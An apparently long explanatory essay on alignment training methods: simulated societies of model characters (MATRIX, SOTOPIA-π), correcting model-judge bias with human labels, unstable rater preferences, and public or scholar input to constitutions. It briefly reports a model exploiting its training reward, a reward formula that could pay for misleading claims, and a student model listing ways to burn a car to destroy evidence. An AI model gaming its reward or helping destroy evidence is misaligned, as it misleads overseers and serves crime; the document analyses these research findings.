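- **Realignment:** it sees a question with a bad answer already attached, and learns to write the comments and a better answer.

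For the first and third kinds, let $J_i$ be the student's loss on answer $i$, which is high when the student finds that answer improbable, and let $r_i$ be the answer's rating. Training reduces

$$J_{\text{best}} + \lambda \sum_{i \ne \text{best}} \max\{J_{\text{best}} - J_i + (r_{\text{best}} - r_i)M,\ 0\},$$

where $\lambda$ and $M$ are constants. The first term makes the best answer more probable. Each term in the sum pushes a worse answer down until its loss exceeds the best answer's by a margin that depends on the ratings. If the best answer has a 7, the margin is $M$ for an answer rated 6 and $5M$ for one rated 2.

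The student was a small model based on Meta's Llama. People rated its answers to 200 test questions an average of 7.35 out of 10 for alignment. The best of the other training methods, using the same simulated data, scored 6.54, and ChatGPT scored 7.72. When the researchers attached a bad answer to each question to mislead the model, the student scored 8.23 and the best other method scored 6.24.

The second result is less impressive than it looks because the realignment examples have almost the same format as the attack, so the student had been trained to resist that one kind of attack. Without those examples, the score was 6.59.

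Liu and colleagues also tested how much the society contributed by generating the data with a single character who had no neighbours. The student trained on this data scored 7.22 on ordinary questions, up from 5.49 before training, which was about 93 per cent of the improvement achieved with the full society. The neighbours mattered more on a test with prompts designed to provoke toxic replies, where the single character produced only about 29 per cent of the improvement.

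The neighbours' standard came from their prompt, which defined an answer in line with shared social values as one that is harmless, unbiased, and honest and helpful. The people who scored the student received the same three criteria, almost word for word. Their scores therefore show that the student learned the designers' definition, but not whether a society left to itself would have reached it. Like Anthropic's principles, these criteria don't settle the daughter's case.

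### One model plays everyone

*Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* (Pang, Tang et al., 2024) introduces MATRIX, a method that builds a new scene for each request. A monopolylogue is a play in which one actor takes every part, and in MATRIX one model plays every role. The model first answers the user, then invents up to four characters. One character represents the user and carries out the answer step by step while the others react. The model also acts as a moderator that rejects impossible actions, decides which characters would notice each event, and critiques each event. At the end, the moderator summarises the consequences, and the model revises its answer.

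This takes about 100 times as long as answering directly, so the researchers fine-tuned the model on the revised answers and some of the scenes. The fine-tuned model answers without running a simulation.

In the published example, a user asks how to steal money from a bank. The model, which has no safety training, lists armed robbery, card skimming, online fraud and terrorist attacks. It then creates a robber, a bank employee and a policeman. The robber studies the bank's security and tries to get into the vault. The employee tries to talk him out of it, but he takes the money and escapes. The policeman steps up patrols and investigates.

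Given the critique prompt, the model predicts an event's possible consequence, then judges whether the event or its consequence would harm the person who asked or "conflict with societal values". When the robber escapes, the model predicts that he may be caught and punished, which someone could compare with police records. The model then adds that this outcome "conflicts with the universal human value of upholding the law". No record could confirm that judgment, and it is also muddled, because catching a robber upholds the law.

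Other critiques fit their events just as badly. When the employee tries to prevent the crime, the critique lists possible financial loss and distress for customers and staff. When the policeman gathers evidence, it lists possible lost lives and trauma. The critiques seem to apply a verdict the model already had, that robbing a bank is wrong, to whatever happened next. The final summary is still sensible, and would lead almost any model to withdraw its advice.

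### How well MATRIX worked

GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model to a version trained on Constitutional AI-style preference labels in 84 per cent of comparisons on one set of questions. When GPT-4 judged only harmlessness, the fine-tuned model won 72 per cent. In a separate test, 35 volunteers compared a smaller MATRIX model with GPT-4 on 100 harmful requests and preferred the MATRIX model overall.

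The volunteers had first read a set of scoring principles and OpenAI's usage policy, so companies' documents helped set the standard here too. The style of refusal probably also mattered. When asked how to burn a car to destroy evidence, GPT-4 replied only that it couldn't assist, while the MATRIX model explained the legal and environmental dangers at length. Anthropic's test of Constitutional AI had already favoured refusals that came with an explanation.

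Pang and colleagues also prove that MATRIX does at least as well as Constitutional AI under certain assumptions. Suppose that a single critique from a scene, used alone, leads to a good answer with probability $p$, and let $\xi$ be the highest success rate of the fixed critique they compare it with, over all questions. Their condition then becomes

$$\sqrt{\xi} < 1 - \sqrt{1-p}.$$

If $p$ is 0.9, the fixed critique must succeed less than 47 per cent of the time on every question, even easy ones. So the proof assumes much of the advantage it is meant to show. It also misdescribes the rival method, in which Bai and colleagues had the model write a new critique of each answer. Finally, the proof takes the set of good answers as given.

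To compare MATRIX with Liu and colleagues' method, the MATRIX team rebuilt the grid of 100 characters but had their own untrained model play and rate them all. In the published example, the student trained on the answers that society rated highest called burning a car a serious crime and then listed four ways to do it. The team also had to simplify the training, so the comparison is imperfect. But Liu and colleagues had found that using characters without preference training barely lowered the student's score (7.31 instead of 7.35), presumably with ChatGPT still observing. Together, these results are indirect evidence that a good rater matters more than well-behaved characters.

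### SOTOPIA-π and the widening gap

In SOTOPIA, a test environment for social skills, two characters with private goals hold a conversation. For example, Samuel wants Mia to join a weekend trip, and Mia already has plans. In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) used this environment for training. GPT-4 wrote new situations and rated from 0 to 10 how far each character achieved its goal. The researchers then trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on highly rated conversations between copies of GPT-4, on its own highly rated conversations, or on both in turn.

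People and GPT-4 then rated the same 28 conversations for each model, all on difficult tasks.

| Model | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Trained on its own conversations | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| Trained on GPT-4's conversations | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| Trained on GPT-4's, then its own | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 itself | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

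The gap between GPT-4's ratings and human ratings roughly quadrupled, from 0.36 to 1.42. GPT-4's ratings rose by 2.46 points and human ratings by 1.40, so about 43 per cent of the gain in GPT-4's ratings did not appear in the human ratings. The best student had nearly caught up with GPT-4 by GPT-4's ratings, but was still almost a point behind by human ratings. These estimates are rough because there were only 28 conversations per model, and even the improvement in human ratings narrowly missed statistical significance.

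Wang and colleagues attribute the widening gap to training on GPT-4's ratings. I think imitation may explain more of it. Training on GPT-4's conversations raised the gap by 0.91, compared with 0.28 for training on the model's own top-rated conversations. That pattern fits preference leakage, in which a judge favors a model trained on the judge's own output. Both kinds of training used GPT-4's ratings to select the data, so the experiment can't fully separate the two causes.

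The ratings also reward characters for achieving their goals, even bad ones, so a character who gives up a plan to hurt someone has failed by the standard used in training. In one test, a character's goal was to injure someone he disliked. The untrained model pursued the plan in every conversation, while the best student model and GPT-4 each did so in 44 per cent. The result pleasantly surprised the researchers, but it comes from nine conversations in a single scenario.

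### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly pursued social skill. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, reward each remark instead of whole conversations. If $G$ is a model's rating of how well the character achieved its goal and $A_t$, between 0 and 1, is a model's estimate of how much remark $t$ contributed, the basic reward is

$$r_t = G \cdot A_t.$$

A remark that contributed 0.5 to a conversation rated 9 earns a reward of 4.5. The full method adds rewards for maintaining the relationship and learning new information. The trained model scored 7.17 out of 10 for goal completion on SOTOPIA's hard tasks and 8.31 on the full set.

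Yu and colleagues point out that, unlike a wrong step in mathematics, a misleading claim can help a negotiator get a better deal. Their formula would then reward the claim, unless the other parts of the reward penalised it. They also report that different models largely agree about which remarks helped, but the models could share the same error.

*One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) had a single model play every participant and learn from the results, as in AlphaZero's self-play. The scores came from GPT-5 rather than the rules of a game. GPT-5 used SOTOPIA's seven criteria, which include achieving goals, keeping secrets and following social rules.

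The trained model became better at seeking compromise and expressing empathy, although the reward didn't score either one separately. For example, one character who wanted fried chicken offered to take a dieting friend to a salad bar the next day. This suggests that practice against an opponent with different aims can produce useful habits. But a GPT-5 model also graded the final tests, so the SOTOPIA-π result is a reason to be cautious about the size of the gains. Jiang and colleagues report that the model found ways to exploit the reward, and they propose filtering out low-quality turns.

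Some recent work uses human evaluators again. In *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026), three graduate students in linguistics jointly chose the best outcomes. Three people with similar training are a narrow panel for judging social conduct, but their judgments don't come from the model that supplied the rewards.

### Who decides what is good

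The characters have surprisingly little say in any of these projects.

| Project | What the characters supply | Who gives the verdict | Standard in the prompt | Human test panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Answers, comments and ratings | Neighbours and ChatGPT | Harmless, unbiased, honest and helpful | Raters given the same criteria |
| MATRIX | Actions and reactions | The model playing the characters | Harm to the user, or conflict with "societal values" | Volunteers who had read OpenAI's policy |
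| SOTOPIA-π | Conversations | GPT-4 | Whether the character achieved its goal | Paid annotators using SOTOPIA's criteria |

MATRIX leaves the most to the model's judgment, because its prompt doesn't define societal values. If the assistant supports the daughter's decision, a scene might show her mother weeping and an aunt refusing to speak to her. The model would have to decide whether this conflicts with societal values, and it could cite either family loyalty or personal independence.

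The procedure may also favour one side. MATRIX simulates only the first answer, so if that answer were supportive, the simulation would show the mother's grief but not the daughter's next ten Christmases if she followed the cautious answer instead. The designers also influence the cast through their prompt, which asks for front-line workers, managers, government staff and ordinary civilians. These roles suit a bank robbery better than a family quarrel.

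### Do norms come from interaction?

Liu and colleagues justify their approach by noting that people learn norms by interacting, getting feedback and adjusting, while language models train in isolation. Supporters could add that people worked out the rules for queueing or sharing an office kitchen by reacting to each other, without anyone calculating the correct ones. If norms arise this way, a realistic enough society of models might produce them too, and developers wouldn't need a checker for values.

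The problem with the simulated reactions is that no one has been harmed. When someone in a real office keeps eating other people's lunches, a colleague goes hungry, complains, and tells the others, who stop trusting the thief. A rule develops because someone lost something and could make trouble about it. A simulated colleague doesn't go hungry, and its complaint is the model's prediction of what such a person would write, based on text by people who already had the rule.

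Simulated characters can't change the terms of their society either. No neighbour on Liu and colleagues' grid could reject the three criteria or leave for another society. By the information argument, more characters add no information about right behaviour beyond what the prompt and the model playing them already contain.

A developer could give the characters stakes, such as points for food and money, and let them bargain. They might then develop conventions nobody had written down, like who goes first at a narrow bridge. But the developer would have to decide how many points to deduct for a lost lunch or a lost friendship, which is the same problem as choosing the shoppers' utility formula.

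Real interaction doesn't guarantee good norms. For centuries, English law gave most of a wife's property to her husband, and it changed after women it had harmed campaigned against it. A society simulated from the writing of 1800 would probably have endorsed the old rule, because the simulated wives would have had no property at stake and few of the texts would have contained objections for them to repeat.

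Simulated groups may also lose the dissent that changes norms. *LLMs are Introvert* (2025) compared simulated groups with three real episodes on social media and found that the simulated ones became slightly more biased and slightly less diverse over time. The paper covers how opinions spread online, which is only one part of how norms form.

### Rehearsing known norms

Pang and colleagues make a more modest claim that these objections don't refute. They say that MATRIX activates what the model has already learned about norms rather than adding new knowledge. This is useful because a model that has learned a norm can still fail to identify cases where it applies.

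Suppose a manager asks an assistant to tell the whole team that a project is late because a colleague is on leave with depression. A model focused on writing a clear email might do it. If the model first simulates the colleague reading the message, it is more likely to notice the breach of privacy and write "on leave" instead. Nearly everyone already accepts that norm, so the simulation only has to remind the model of it. Pang and colleagues' tests support this, since answers became less harmful as the researchers added more characters and events.

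Rehearsal could improve the reply to the daughter too. A scene might include a younger brother who still lives at home, and both sides might ask him to carry messages. The assistant could then ask her whether she has siblings and how she would like to stay in touch with them, which is helpful whatever she decides. If the revised reply told her to stay in contact for her brother's sake, the model would have decided how much his discomfort should count against her wish to leave, which the rehearsal did not show.

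## Correcting model-written labels with human judgments

Most of the methods described so far depend on labels or reactions written by a model, and generating more of them doesn't remove a bias they all share. But a developer can measure that bias by having people label a small random sample of the same examples. The developer can then adjust the model's average by the average difference between the human and model labels in that sample.

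*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a general statistical method. Its simplest form is an old technique from survey sampling. The human labels here only measure the error in the model's labels, so there can be far fewer of them than the reference examples that developers mix into repeated training to keep a model from drifting.

### How the correction works

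Suppose a company wants to know how often people would approve of its assistant's replies to users with family problems. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if a model judge approves of reply $x$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $Y$ be a person's verdict on the same scale. The judge labels $N$ replies. People label another $n$ replies, chosen at random, and the judge labels those too. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(Y_j - f(x_j)\big).$$

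The first term is the judge's average, and the second is the average human-minus-model difference. The judge's bias enters the two terms with opposite signs, so it cancels out on average, however large it is. The variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{Y-f}^2}{n},$$

where $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the judge's labels and $\sigma_{Y-f}$ that of the differences. With human labels alone, the variance would be $\sigma_Y^2/n$. Model labels are cheap enough to make the first term negligible, so the correction helps if the differences vary less than the human labels do.

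Say the judge labels 100,000 replies and approves 62 per cent. People label 490 others and disagree with the judge on 64, rejecting 54 that it approved and approving 10 that it rejected. The average difference between the human labels and the judge's is $(10-54)/490$, or about −9 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 53 per cent. Without the correction, the company would have reported 62 per cent, which is about 9 points too high, with a margin of error of only 0.3 points.

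In this example, the standard deviation is about 0.50 for the human labels and 0.35 for the differences. The corrected estimate has a margin of error of 3.1 points. The company would need 1,000 human labels to get the same margin without model labels. With unlimited model labels, it needs about half as many, because the number required is proportional to the variance and $0.35^2/0.50^2 = 0.49$.

If a judge's labels are only weakly related to people's, using them can make the estimate worse, because the differences between the judge's labels and the human labels may vary more than the human labels themselves. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the judge's labels in both terms of the estimate by a weight, $\lambda$, chosen from the data. With a weight of zero, the estimate uses only the human labels. In the example, the best weight is about 0.77, which would reduce the number of human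 labels needed from 490 to about 440.

In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) applied the method to machine translation, which also has no checker. They compared translation systems using a few human ratings and many automatic ones. With the best weight on the automatic ratings, the share of human ratings saved is roughly the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences. Squaring removes the sign, so even a judge that consistently scores the worse reply higher can save human labels. Training on that judge's scores would make a model worse, but here the human ratings show that the scores are reversed, and the weight becomes negative to correct for it.

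### Limits of the correction

The sample that humans label must be random, and the judge must not have been trained on it. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) uses data on house prices to show that reusing training data makes the margin of error too small. It also shows that no method it tested, including using human labels alone, gives the right estimate when labels are missing for reasons related to what they would have been. Labels for advice could easily go missing in this way, for example if raters skip the most distressing conversations.

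A correction measured on one assistant may not suit another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that using the same calibration data for two models can greatly exaggerate the difference between them, because the judge makes different errors on each. Companies often choose which models to compare next based on earlier results, which violates the usual assumption that sampling is fixed in advance. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to that case.

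More importantly, the method corrects only the average, not the individual labels. The company learns that the judge is 9 points too generous, but not which of its 100,000 verdicts are wrong. If the judge has a 30-point bias on prompts about estranged parents, and these are one in a thousand, the bias moves the overall average by only 0.03 points. So rare subjects need their own human samples, as they do with spot checks.

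Researchers have begun to use similar corrections in training, where the model learns from the biased average. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) reports better results from correction than from simply mixing a few human preference labels with many model-written ones. *ABC-Align* (2026) also uses a small trusted set to correct a teacher model's labels, and its advantage is largest when trusted labels are scarcest.

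### Why a judge won't beat twice the data

The example's saving of about half is close to the most a developer can expect when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that in this case no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

They assume that each reply is either good or bad, that the expensive labels come from a random sample, and that the estimate has to be right on average. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. An estimate that uses the judge as well as possible is then worth at most

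$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times as many human labels as the developer actually has, even with unlimited model labels. Dorner and colleagues then show that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right. The factor is therefore at most two.

Suppose an assistant gives 900 good replies out of 1,000, and a judge assesses 90 per cent of them all correctly. The judge makes 100 mistakes, as many as there are bad replies. Its usefulness depends on which replies it gets wrong.

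| Judge | Bad replies caught, out of 100 | Good replies rejected, out of 900 | Human labels needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 100 | 556 |
| Balanced | 50 | 50 | 802 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

All three judges are right 90 per cent of the time. The strict one catches every bad reply, but half the replies it rejects are good, so people still have to do much of the labelling. The balanced one has no overall bias, but it reduces the number of human labels needed by only a fifth. A high rate of agreement is therefore a poor guide to how much human work a judge can replace.

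The limit matters most for new models, which are often better than any available judge and which developers most need to evaluate. Uncorrected judges are particularly misleading for these models because they mark down correct answers to questions they get wrong themselves. When Dorner and colleagues used the answers of Meta's Llama-3-70B as the key for a multiple-choice test on which it scored 79 per cent, the resulting ranking of ten leading models was badly out of order.

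In the paper's experiments with yes-or-no verdicts, the factor was often well below two and exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Letting the judge report probabilities helped a little.

A better judge raises the limit. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the factor can reach four. Such a judge is realistic when judging is much easier than doing the task, as when checking whether a reply explains how to break into the neighbour's wifi. It is less realistic for the reply to the daughter, because judging the advice takes much the same understanding of families as giving it.

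The proof assumes the human labels are correct. Dorner and colleagues point out that poorly instructed crowdworkers can be biased too, in which case their labels need correcting against more reliable ones.

### Answers from people who hold no view

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers have worked hard on combining human ratings without checking whether the ratings express preferences at all. People often answer a question just because someone asked it. In a study of political opinion, Philip Converse (1964) found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same question months apart. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can greatly change the results.

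Other people form a view on the spot, and the wording influences it. A treatment gets more support when described as having a 90 per cent survival rate than a 10 per cent death rate. Raters can also interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another comforting and a third practical.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these problems in PRISM, the chatbot ratings described earlier, and in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is. When the same person in PRISM rated two very similar exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20 per cent of cases. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, one person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

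The researchers examined 44 cases in which a person had given clearly different scores to the same exchange, and judged that 57 per cent showed no underlying preference. That figure doesn't apply to ratings in general, because they had selected only inconsistent ones. Many of the exchanges were also greetings or other small talk, on which few people would have a view. On value-laden subjects, they mostly found views formed on the spot. The PluriHarms evidence is also narrow, since it comes from seven pairs of requests, but people's moderate agreement with themselves in PRISM-X supports the same conclusion.

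Random answers can do more than add noise. Suppose 30 per cent of raters have no view about a reply and click at random, while 80 per cent of the rest approve of it. The measured approval is

$$0.7 \times 80\% + 0.3 \times 50\% = 71\%.$$

If a judge correctly estimated 80 per cent approval among people with a view, prediction-powered inference would change that estimate to 71 per cent. Collecting more human labels would only make the company more confident in the 71 per cent figure.

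Ghafouri and colleagues propose several tests to find such answers. Developers could repeat some items weeks later, reword others without changing their meaning, shuffle the order of replies, and check whether a person takes a consistent position across related questions. They would then drop answers that show no sign of a preference, fix confusing questions, and treat views formed on the spot with caution. This need not be expensive, because repeating a small subset of items would reveal a lot.

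These tests measure whether a rater's judgments are stable, not whether they are right. A rater who always sides with parents would pass them all, while one who chose the supportive reply to the daughter on Monday and the cautious one on Friday would fail, though the second may have understood the problem better. A rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" would also pass, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews and other methods to find differences in interpretation.

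Dropping inconsistent raters can also change whose values count. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. Keeping only those raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering would improve a reward model. Even if the remaining raters hold firmer views, a developer would need a separate reason to prefer their stricter standard.

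Correcting a judge moves its average towards the answers people gave. This is an improvement only if those answers are the right target. Two other proposals ask people for more considered answers than a click.

### Public input to a constitution

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, asked 1,002 American adults to help write the principles for an assistant. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants voted on statements using Polis, an online platform for public consultation, and could add their own after voting on 30. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

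The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training on principles couldn't satisfy, such as keeping up with the news. This left 275 statements. An algorithm divided the participants into two groups with different voting patterns, one about twice as large as the other. The researchers then scored each statement $s$ by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

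$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

This "group-aware consensus" measure gives higher scores to statements that both groups support. If 98 per cent of the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller one agree with a statement, it scores 0.69. If 86 per cent of each group agree, it scores 0.74, although fewer people support it overall. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would qualify. The researchers chose that cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's constitution.

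They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, which shared about half their ideas. The public constitution put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models scored about the same in language, mathematics and helpfulness. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Raters slightly favoured Anthropic's model for harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence, while Anthropic's model refused to answer.

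The experiment shows that ordinary people can write usable principles without greatly reducing a model's abilities. It also gives people outside the company some say in its standard, and a person who dislikes a result may still accept it if the process was fair. But the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution, and a model, rather than people, still applied the principles to each pair of replies.

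*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that this is a kind of majority rule. Group-aware consensus partly answers the objection because it protects the smaller of the two groups, but it doesn't protect a religious minority that makes up 3 per cent of each. People in other countries and Americans whom the screening excluded could also object.

Consensus also leaves out most of what the daughter's case requires. Both groups would probably agree that an assistant should be honest and respectful, but either reply could meet those principles. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they adopted each principle separately and left the model to resolve conflicts between them. Selecting for agreement has the same drawback here as in the ETHICS dataset.

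Companies have since made more limited use of public input. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its Model Spec. Respondents mostly agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI changed some of the parts they disagreed with. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic describes the current text as its own vision for Claude's values and behaviour.

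### Paying scholars to write answers

*Pay people to create high quality alignment training data* (testingthewaters, 2026), a short post published on the online forum LessWrong in November 2026, suggests a different source. Developers would pay scholars and moral thinkers from many traditions to explain in detail how they would handle hard cases. The scholars would also hold long conversations in the role of the assistant, which is faster than writing essays. The post suggests collecting perhaps two gigabytes or more of data and using some of it for testing.

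Nobody has tried this yet. Two gigabytes of English is about 330 million words, which would cost about \$67 million to write at 500 careful words an hour and \$100 an hour. A smaller collection might be enough, since Anthropic used three million tokens of written advice to greatly reduce Claude's misbehaviour in tests. People could write that much for about \$450,000 at the same rates.

The scholars would add information from outside the model and its instructions. They would give reasons, which a preference label omits, and could address the conflicts that the public constitution left open. A Confucian scholar might advise the daughter to keep some contact out of duty to her mother, while a liberal philosopher might support her decision and explain what she could still owe her family. A developer with both answers could at least see where they disagree and why. Scholars are less likely than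 crowdworkers to answer without holding a view, though Ghafouri and colleagues warn that even sophisticated people may lack stable opinions on questions they haven't considered.

Someone would still have to choose the traditions, the scholars and how much each contributes. If a company hired equal numbers of scholars from ten traditions, each tradition would supply a tenth of the data, whether it had a billion followers or ten thousand. Members of a tradition might reject the scholar chosen to represent it. People without academic training could reasonably ask why professors should decide how an assistant talks to them about their mothers. Training on every answer also wouldn't determine which one the daughter gets, and the model might learn to give the most common one.

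A company could also use scholars' verdicts in prediction-powered inference. Suppose scholars labelled the 490 replies in the earlier example and were on average 20 points stricter than the judge, instead of 9. The corrected approval rate would be 42 per cent instead of 53. Both figures could be accurate, so the company would have to decide whose approval its assistant should seek.
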